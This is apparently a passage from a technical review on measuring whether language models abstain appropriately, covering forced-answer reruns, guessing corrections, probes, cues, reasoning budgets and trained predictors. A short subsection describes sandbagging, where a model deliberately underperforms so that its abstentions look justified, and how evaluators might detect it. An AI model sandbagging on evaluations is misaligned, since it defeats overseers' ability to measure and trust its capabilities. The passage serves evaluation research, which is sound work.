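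With that caution, the main finding is that models recognise faulty questions better than their own limits. On questions that require factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 for recognising faulty questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. High accuracy did not guarantee that a model recognised its limits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.3% of the answerable maths problems but scored only 23.3 for recognising its limits on them.

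Qwen3-235B comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning, or "thinking", version. On the maths problems, their accuracy was nearly the same (78.9% and 80.0%), but the ordinary version scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits and the thinking version scored 0.0. The zero means that the thinking version never replied "model uncertain" to a problem it had failed, though it could have called the problem faulty instead of answering. Unnecessary abstention might have inflated the 84.8, but it can't explain the zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads models to treat every problem as solvable and to attribute their failures to the question.

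The effect is less simple in the other models. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, had the highest score on the maths problems, 89.5. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's score on maths from 52.2 to 35.0 but raised its score on factual questions from 55.2 to 65.0.

Ren and colleagues also tried a prompt that only asks for an answer. Models answered more factual questions correctly with it than with prompts that allowed abstention, but the difference was small on reasoning problems. They attribute the lower scores under the abstention prompts to caution rather than lost ability. If so, the benchmark gave credit for some unnecessary abstentions on factual questions. Running the answer-only prompt on the questions each model declined would supply the missing second pass.

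Comparing accuracy before and after training can sometimes help show whether a model has learned to abstain on questions it could answer. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on altered maths problems, rewarding it for right answers and for naming the right kind of uncertainty. Its score for recognising its limits on the test's maths problems rose from 23.3 to 53.5, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 72.3% to 73.4%. Since accuracy didn't fall, the model probably learned to abstain on problems it used to get wrong rather than ones it used to get right.

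### Correcting for lucky guesses

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues made models answer questions they had declined. They used 1,000 logic questions, half true and half false, and three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When they added "Unknown" to the choices, the models picked it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

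Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and reran the declined questions. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers conclude that the abstentions came from bias rather than inability. When asked why they had abstained, the models replied in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, not that they were unable to answer it. Asking a model why it abstained therefore can't replace the rerun.

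The 66% includes lucky guesses, so it has to be corrected before it can support the conclusion of Ling and colleagues. Suppose that a model either can answer a question or picks true or false at random, and let k be the share of declined questions that it can answer. It gets all of those right and half of the others, so k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which gives k = 0.32. Out of 100 declined questions, the models could answer 32, guessed 34 correctly and guessed 34 wrongly. On this assumption, about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary and two thirds were appropriate. The bias that Ling and colleagues found is real, but it doesn't account for most of the abstentions.

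Their study of the models' written reasoning fits this more modest interpretation. They used a separate language model to judge which conclusion each piece of reasoning supported. When the tested model abstained, its reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. These figures are rough, because the judging model was often mistaken even when "Unknown" wasn't an option. Still, they are weak evidence that the models usually had the right answer before abstaining.

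With more options, guesses succeed less often and the correction is smaller. For questions with m options, the number the model knew is the number of right forced answers minus 1/(m − 1) of the wrong ones. Suppose a model declines 300 four-option questions and gets 120 right when forced. The 180 wrong answers are three quarters of its guesses, so it also guessed 60 right, which leaves 60 that it knew. The evaluator should report about 60 unnecessary abstentions rather than 120. The 95% margin is about ±22, because the correction magnifies the sampling error.

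This calculation assumes that the model either can answer a question with certainty or picks evenly among all the options. Partial knowledge makes it overestimate how many questions the model can answer. A model that can answer none of the 300 with certainty might still rule out two options on 180 of them. By guessing, it would get 90 of those right, plus 30 of the other 120, for the same total of 120. False beliefs make the calculation underestimate instead. If they lead the model to pick a wrong answer on 60 of the questions, it guesses on fewer, and the same 120 right answers imply that it could answer 80 with certainty.

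For true-or-false questions, the 66% figure could also mean that the models had a 66% chance of answering each declined question correctly. In that case, they should have answered all of these questions if the answer threshold was 60%, but none if it was 70%. Distinguishing this case from a mixture of known answers and blind guesses requires repeated sampling.

Uneven guessing is easier to deal with. Ling and colleagues balanced the true and false questions in the full set, but the questions the model declined may not have been balanced. If two thirds of those were false, a model that always guessed "false" would score about 66% without knowing anything. The evaluator can check for this by calculating accuracy separately on the true and the false questions. If the model knows the same share of each, that share equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one, whichever answer the model favors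 when guessing. For a model that always answers "false", the accuracies are 0 and 1, so the estimate is correctly zero.

The correction for guessing estimates how many answers the model knew but doesn't identify which ones. It makes little difference for open-ended questions, such as the date of the Tay Bridge disaster, because a blind guess is almost never right.

### Confidence measured before the model can abstain

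*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* combines forced and free answers in much the same order as Koriat and Goldsmith, and asks whether confidence in a forced answer predicts a later abstention. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into four-option ones and ran four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to its choice, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked it to state its confidence in words.
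2. The model saw the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence while it answered questions with the option to abstain.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated level, and varied that level from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. The model's confidence when it had to answer predicted these abstentions better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the wording of the question. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But confidence alone was far from a complete predictor, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing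 the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect. Difficulty scored 0.019.

According to the paper, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, but the paper's coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%. An evaluator shouldn't rely on either figure as the model's own answer threshold. Confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

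The third phase is the best evidence that confidence causes abstention rather than just accompanying it. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers lowered its confidence most and on 7.0% when they raised it most, while the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it stayed right on the questions it was already answering correctly, it got about half of the additional ones right, twice the rate of blind guessing. Raising confidence is therefore another way to get answers to declined questions without rewording the prompt, though it requires access to the model's internals. In the fourth phase, stricter instructions led to more abstention, but GPT-4o didn't follow them literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even if told to answer whenever its confidence was above 46%.

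The totals for GPT-4o also give a rough count of its unnecessary abstentions. If it was right equally often in both phases on the questions it chose to answer, it must have got 337 of the 566 declined questions right when forced, or about 60%. Correcting for guessing among four options reduces this to 261 known answers, or 46%. But the wrong options weren't equally plausible. One question asked who received an engineering award, and one option was "Golden Gate". If GPT-4o was choosing between two plausible options each time, the estimate drops to 108 known answers, or 19%. The count therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator writes the wrong options, a problem that open questions avoid.

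### Whether a forced answer shows what the model would have said

A forced answer is a reply to a different prompt, so it may differ from the answer the model would have given if it had chosen to answer in the first pass. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, only 1.1% of answers changed between the forced test and the free one. This suggests that forcing people to answer rarely changes what they say, but the students took the second test immediately after the first and could remember their answers.

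A model's preferred answer can change when the option to abstain is removed, especially on questions it had declined. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared which of four answers each model ranked highest when it could abstain and when it had to answer. For Qwen 80B, the two matched on 90.4% of the questions it answered when allowed to abstain and 76.7% of those it declined. The figures were 91.7% and 67.4% for DeepSeek 671B, and 77.5% and 66.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The preferred answer therefore changed on roughly a quarter to a third of the declined questions.

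Part of this change may come from the wording. The prompt that allowed abstention also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. The forced prompt included neither. An evaluator who removes the option to abstain and these remarks together can't tell which removal changed the answer. Giving the model different amounts of room for reasoning causes the same problem. If it can work through a question in the second pass but had to answer immediately in the first, a correct forced answer doesn't show that the abstention was unnecessary.

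An answer that changes with the prompt is also a sign that the model doesn't know the answer well. The evaluator can therefore ask each declined question several times without the option to abstain, varying the wording and the order of the answer choices. A model that is right every time could very probably have answered correctly in the first pass, but if it is right only once in five attempts, the abstention was probably appropriate.

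Some models still abstain on some questions in the second pass. The evaluator can then report a range, as with abstentions among repeated samples. Suppose a model declines 400 questions and, when forced to answer them, gets 150 right, gets 200 wrong and still abstains on 50. It would then have answered between 150 and 200 of the 400 correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the guessing correction applies to both ends of the range.

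It also helps to test the forced prompt on some questions that the model answered in the first pass. If the model got 80% of 200 such questions right the first time and gets 80% right again with the forced prompt, the new prompt probably has little effect on its ability to answer. If the figure drops to 70%, forcing an answer makes the model less accurate, and the second pass probably underestimates how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

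## Allowing for knowledge that a model holds but does not produce

Repeated sampling and the second pass both judge a model by the answers it produces. But a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it, so a wrong or missing answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model on its own rare correct answers made those answers reliable, and attributes the gain to better access rather than new knowledge. If that is right, the model already stored some facts that it nearly always got wrong. Before the training, abstaining on them would usually have spared the user a false answer. Whether abstaining was appropriate depends on whether the evaluator takes "can answer" to mean that the model stores the fact or that it reliably produces it.

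### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the extent to which it scores correct answers above incorrect ones, so the measure does not depend on any single reply. The evaluator collects plausible answers to a question, pairs each correct one with each incorrect one, and calculates K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, so a model that ranks six of them correctly has a K of 0.75.

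The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. For these, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

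The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.
2. They collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each question, and a language model graded them.
3. They added the reference answer to the list if the model hadn't produced it, which was the case for 64% of questions.
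4. They scored every answer by all four methods and compared the resulting values of K.

The internal score gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under the stricter conditions that no sample was correct in any wording and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%. No cut-off for repeated samples would put those questions in the within-ability group.

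Ranking an answer first is easier than producing it, and a correct answer can come first by luck if the list contains few wrong ones. The probe probably didn't just favor the dataset's wording, because it was trained on answers that the model had generated. Gekhman and colleagues found that users could obtain little of this knowledge. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to the list, which requires already knowing the answer.

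### Supplying the start of the answer

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue often find it when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar cue by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. A token is the unit in which a model writes, usually a word or part of one. They tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

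Giving a model the correct first token of the answer corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, this cue corrected 46.7% of 3,058 errors and made 4.2% of the previously correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The researchers also gave two Llama models the most likely incorrect first token among the model's own candidates. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.3% of these questions correctly without a cue, 86.1% with the correct first token and 51.7% with the incorrect one.

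These controls show that the first token has to be right, but not that the model held the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions whose answers were of the same type and had first tokens that the model assigned about equal probability. They tested each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. If the cue only narrowed the choice, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

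This is good evidence that models recognize some correct starts they wouldn't have produced, but the effect is modest. If a model either recognizes the correct start or favors one of the two at random, then by the same reasoning as for lucky guesses, it recognized the start on only 20% to 33% of these questions. So some of the corrected answers that followed the cue were probably good guesses rather than recalled facts.

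The models also rarely found the correct start by themselves. Llama 3.1 8B gained little from trying 36 possible first characters and choosing by confidence, because it usually gave higher confidence to its own wrong start.

### Storage and recall in frontier models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models get facts wrong because the facts were never stored or because the models can't recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight replies to each question. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it more than half the time when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, without reasoning first. They call it known if, without that text, the model can answer each of four questions about it more than half the time. Two of the questions are direct and two are reversed. A direct question might be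 where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a reversed one might be which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

| Model | Encoded (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known with or without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |

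The researchers conclude that frontier models are limited mainly by recall rather than storage, whereas small models lack many of the facts altogether. Obscure facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular ones, but it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

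Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts, or about 79% of all the facts, rather than 61.8%. The 79% figure is fairer for a benchmark that asks each question in one direction, and it still leaves a gap of about 16 percentage points between encoded and recalled facts. The Wikipedia text may also have helped models infer facts they hadn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess. The high rates of encoding may not extend to facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data.

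These results, like those from the probe and the cue, mostly concern wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues excluded replies that didn't attempt an answer from their accuracy figures, which made little difference because such replies were rare. None of the three studies measured how often models had stored the answer when they abstained.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering helps even with simple facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be encoded but not directly known, but less than 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, gave the right answer at least once on more questions but were consistently right on fewer.

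Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On 2,000 questions, most of which required only one fact, reasoning increased the share that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it. That measure counts lucky guesses, but accuracy on single attempts also rose.

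Some of the gain from reasoning doesn't depend on its content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one of the two question sets was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts while reasoning helped further, and a short list of those facts restored most of the benefit even with reasoning switched off. But when the model invented facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

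Sok and colleagues compared reasoning with their cue. With reasoning and 16 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat success in this test as a sign that the fact was encoded, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues test encoding without reasoning, because a model that reasons may infer or guess an answer it never stored.

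Longer reasoning isn't always better. The repeated filler helped up to 2,048 tokens on one question set, after which the benefit shrank. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found no consistent improvement in factual accuracy when 14 models used more computation. How often they gave false answers changed largely because they became more or less willing to answer. These findings are compatible, since switching reasoning on may help even if extending it doesn't. An evaluator should therefore report the reasoning budget with the results.

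### One question under three definitions

The evaluator can define ability as what the model produces in normal use, what it can produce with more reasoning or a cue, or what its internal states encode. The choice matters a lot in an example from *Inside-Out*, where Gemma 2 9B is asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Suppose Gemma replies "I don't know".

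In normal use, the question is beyond Gemma's ability. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, and it gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo", which the researchers also accepted, 1.2%. If Gemma hadn't abstained, it would most likely have named the wrong company, so the abstention was appropriate.

The researchers didn't test Gemma with reasoning on this question. Suppose with reasoning it recalls the bus and answers correctly in 14 of 20 runs. With an answer threshold of 50%, the question would be within its ability and the abstention unnecessary. If it answered correctly in only four runs, the abstention would still be appropriate. A first-token cue would be a poor test here because "Volvo" is already in the question.

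Gemma knows the answer if judged by its internal states. The probe scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" (0.465) and "Volvo" (0.080), above the highest-scoring wrong answer, "BMW Group" (0.065), so K is 1. Ranking the same answers by how likely Gemma is to generate them gives a K of only 3/8. Asking Gemma whether each answer is correct gives 5/8, because it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being correct.

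| Definition of ability | Group | Verdict on "I don't know" | Verdict on "BMW" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces in normal use | Beyond ability | Appropriate abstention | Missed abstention |
| What it produces with reasoning (supposing 14 of 20 right) | Within ability | Unnecessary abstention | Ordinary error |
| What its internal states encode | Within ability | Unnecessary abstention | Ordinary error |

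The choice of what counts as ability can also reverse the result for a whole benchmark. The figures for GPT-5 from Calderon and colleagues imply that it fails to produce 382 of 1,000 facts without reasoning. Suppose it abstained on exactly those. If ability means what it produces without reasoning, none of its abstentions would be unnecessary. If ability includes what it can recall with reasoning, 223 would be unnecessary, and if it includes every fact the model encodes, 337 would be.

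### Choosing a definition

The best argument for judging a model by normal use is that users receive the answers it produces that way. If a user overrules Gemma's abstention, Gemma will probably answer "BMW", however well a probe can rank the alternatives. This definition also gives the evaluator the probability of a correct answer, which is needed to apply an answer threshold. Its drawback is that a model with poor recall can abstain on many facts it has stored and still receive a perfect score. But this is a failure of recall rather than abstention, and it will show up as low accuracy.

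It makes sense to count answers that the model reaches only with more reasoning if the user can switch reasoning on, or if the model can decide to reason for longer. In that case, "I don't know" may mean that the model gave up too early. But there is no natural limit on how much reasoning to allow. A model may fail a question with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer it correctly with 2,000, and the extra reasoning takes more time and money. It is harder to justify counting answers that the model gives only after a cue, because the evaluator takes the cue from the answer key.

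Internal states are most useful to developers. If a fact is missing, the model needs new information, but if it is stored and inaccessible, different training may be enough. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and a better probe may find knowledge that a weaker one missed. More importantly, a probe ranking an answer first doesn't mean the model can give it. Training a model to answer every question whose answer a probe detects would lead to many wrong answers unless the model's recall improved too.

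Most evaluations should therefore judge abstentions by what the model produces in normal use, with the reasoning budget that users will get. If users can choose a larger budget, the evaluator can repeat the grouping with it and report both results. Cues and probes are better used to explain abstentions than to judge whether they were appropriate.

### Whether the model is trying

Any measure based on a model's answers assumes that the model answers as well as it can when tested. It may fall short unintentionally. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts. A model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

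In both cases, questions that the model could have answered end up in the beyond-ability group, and abstaining on them counts as appropriate. Suppose a model declines 400 questions, of which it could have answered 150. If it gives wrong answers to 100 of those 150 in the second pass, the evaluator will find only 50 unnecessary abstentions. More samples won't correct this if the model holds back every time, so a model that consistently underperforms will seem to abstain appropriately even when it doesn't.

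The evaluator can look for knowledge the model holds but didn't produce by repeating the test with different prompts and by asking the model to reason. A large rise in accuracy means the first grouping underestimated the model. Multiple-choice questions provide another check. A model that doesn't know the answers should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so a score of only ten is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may be avoiding answers it knows, but it may also hold false beliefs that match the wrong options.

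A probe offers some protection against a model that is deliberately holding back, because it reads the hidden states instead of the reply. But Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on questions the model had answered correctly and tested it only on models responding to ordinary prompts, so it might not work as well on a model that is holding back.

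## Estimating ability from difficulty, subject or a trained predictor

Sometimes an evaluator can't sample a model's answers or make it answer the questions it declined, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or only published totals are available. The evaluator then has to use a less reliable estimate of what the model could have answered. One option is to group the questions by an observable feature, such as subject, and estimate the model's ability for each group. Another is to train a predictor on questions the model has already got right or wrong, and apply it to the rest.

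### Grouping questions by observable features

Evaluators can group questions by subject, language, how hard people find them, how well known the person or thing in the question is, or how many other models answer correctly. Ravikumar suggests difficulty or subject bins as a stopgap. These bins are available now and don't rely on the model's own confidence. He also wants estimates from repeated samples, with error margins, wherever two bins are close enough to change a ranking.

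Binning questions by a feature is useful only if the feature tracks the ability of the model under test. The best-known test of popularity as a proxy is *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from 16 types of Wikidata facts. The paper measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. For GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest of the ten models tested, the correlation between popularity (on a log scale) and a right answer was roughly 0.4, so popularity explained about 16% of the variation. For a small GPT-Neo model, the correlation was about 0.1.

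For some types of question, popularity did not predict accuracy because the models could guess. When asked which country a place was in, they were often right however obscure the place was, probably because they used clues in its name. GPT-3 davinci-003 also got 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions right. If it had abstained on all 4,000, an evaluator who assumed they were beyond its ability would have overlooked about 760 abstentions on questions it could get right.

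Popularity is an even weaker guide to what current models can't answer. Calderon and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro could correctly answer questions about 60% or so of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, even without reasoning.

Human difficulty has a similar problem, especially for models that reason. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from a school maths competition, scored for difficulty by students' results. They trained a predictor of success for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning. The rank correlation between predicted difficulty for the model and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning to about 0.45 at high. At every setting, the predictor forecast the model's failures better than the students' results did. A bin of problems that students find hard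 may therefore contain many that the model can solve.

Other models' results are a better guide, but they still misclassify many questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Sorting factual questions by whether one other model got them right would therefore put about one in five in the wrong group. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions even if their successes were unrelated.

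### What totals can prove

Even a well-chosen bin gives only a total number of abstentions, and whether that total is appropriate depends on how many of the questions the model can answer. Suppose a bin contains 100 hard questions, of which model A can answer 60 and model B can answer 10. Both abstain on 50. Only 40 of the questions are beyond A, so at least 10 of its abstentions were unnecessary. B answered 50 questions but can answer only 10, so at least 40 of its answers were missed abstentions. An evaluator who knew only that the bin was hard would judge the two models alike.

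In general, let n be the number of questions in the bin, K the number the model can answer, and D the number it declines. The number of unnecessary abstentions, u, is at least K + D − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of K and D. The number of missed abstentions is u + n − K − D.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 60 | 10 |
| Questions it declines | 50 | 50 |
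| Unnecessary abstentions | 10 to 50 | 0 to 10 |
| Missed abstentions | 0 to 40 | 40 to 50 |

The verdict on B is fairly clear, but A could have behaved well or very badly. It could have declined all 40 questions beyond its ability and only 10 of the 60 it could answer, or it could have answered all 40 and declined 50 of the 60.

The width of the range is the smallest of K, n − K, D and n − D. Totals are therefore most informative when the model can answer, or declines, nearly all or nearly none of the questions in a bin. If it can answer 50 of 100 questions and declines 50, it could have abstained unnecessarily on any number from 0 to 50.

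Splitting such a bin by subject can narrow the range. Suppose 50 of the questions are on history, where the model can answer 45 and declines 10, and the other 50 are on geography, where it can answer 5 and declines 40. The model made between 5 and 10 unnecessary abstentions in history and at most 5 in geography. The range for the whole bin shrinks from 0–50 to 5–15.

K is usually an estimate too. If model A's 60% came from a random sample of 100 questions in a much larger bin, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. At the lower end, A can answer only about half the questions in the bin, and we can no longer prove from the totals that any of its abstentions were unnecessary.

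Comparing the number of right answers with and without the option to abstain is much more useful. If model A gets 60 questions right when it has to answer and 45 when it can abstain, and its answers otherwise stay the same, it withheld 15 right answers. Published results rarely include both figures. Ravikumar reprints SimpleQA results from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and 48.1% wrong, and did not attempt 9.2%. Its unnecessary abstentions can't have exceeded 9.2% of the questions, so wrong answers were a much bigger problem.

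For Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only 24.7% of the questions, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 75.3%, which is too wide to be useful. Haiku was right on 21% of the questions it attempted. If it would have been no more accurate on the questions it skipped, unnecessary abstentions made up at most about 16% of all questions. That assumption is plausible, but it takes for granted that the model doesn't skip the questions it knows best, which is part of what the evaluator wants to find out.

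### Comparing abstention between groups of users

A model that abstains more often in one language than another may know less in that language or be needlessly cautious in it. Ravikumar gives the example of medical questions in Swahili, where abstaining is appropriate if the model lacks the knowledge. But if it abstains more on questions of equal difficulty, Swahili speakers lose answers that others get. He recommends an audit that uses questions matched for difficulty and reports each group's abstention rate beside its accuracy on attempted questions.

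Suppose a model abstains on 10% of the English questions and 40% of the Swahili ones. If it is right on 85% of the English questions it attempts and 55% of the Swahili ones, it probably knows less in Swahili. If it is instead right on 85% in English and 95% in Swahili, it is probably applying a stricter standard in Swahili.

Accuracy on attempted questions can't always separate the harmless case from the harmful one, although Ravikumar claims it does. Suppose the model attempts 60 of 100 Swahili questions and gets them all right. It may have answered everything it knew, or it may have known 90 answers and withheld 30. The audit shows 40% abstention and 100% accuracy either way.

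Matching the questions is also difficult, because a question and its translation may be equally hard for a doctor but not for the model. Matching them by the model's success would solve this, but it requires the forced answers the audit was meant to replace. The audit is more useful for finding groups that warrant a second pass, even if the evaluator can run that pass on only a sample of the declined questions.

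### P(IK), an early trained predictor

A trained predictor gives an estimate for each question instead of a total for the bin. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The procedure had three steps:

1. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, after showing the model ten solved examples.
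2. They turned each answer into a label. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know", so that the labels together reflected the model's expected accuracy.
3. They added an extra output to the model, which gave a probability after the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

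The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, made very well calibrated predictions on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar tasks by comparing a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, passage completion and programming. Neither version had trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

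| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and on passage completion it did worse than always predicting 50%. Its estimates for new tasks were mostly too low. An evaluator who applied a fixed cut-off to them would classify many answerable questions as beyond the model's ability and excuse unnecessary abstentions. Training on more tasks didn't reliably fix this, since on GSM8K it turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

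Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using 650 trivia questions that only the first got right and 826 that only the second got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only the second got right. The second model's averages were 47.7% on its own set and 40.9% on the first model's. P(IK) therefore did reflect what each model knew, but the difference was only five to seven points.

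The name P(IK) can cause confusion because *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the share of correct answers among 20 samples, which is a direct measurement rather than a prediction.

### Predictors for newer models

Later predictors are much easier to train. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states after it read a question but before it began to answer, and averaged them separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's position along it predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Training on about 2,560 trivia questions matched the results from the full training set of over 48,000.

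They compared this probe with an assessor, which predicts from the question's text alone, and with the confidence the model states in words. The probe and the assessor were trained only on trivia. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged here over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
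| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better on familiar questions, although it had no access to the model's internals. The probe did better on new factual questions and simple arithmetic, but no method worked well on GSM8K. An assessor is more practical for a closed or withdrawn model, since it needs only a record of past questions and whether the model answered them correctly. Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can usually also have it answer the question, so a probe mainly saves computation.

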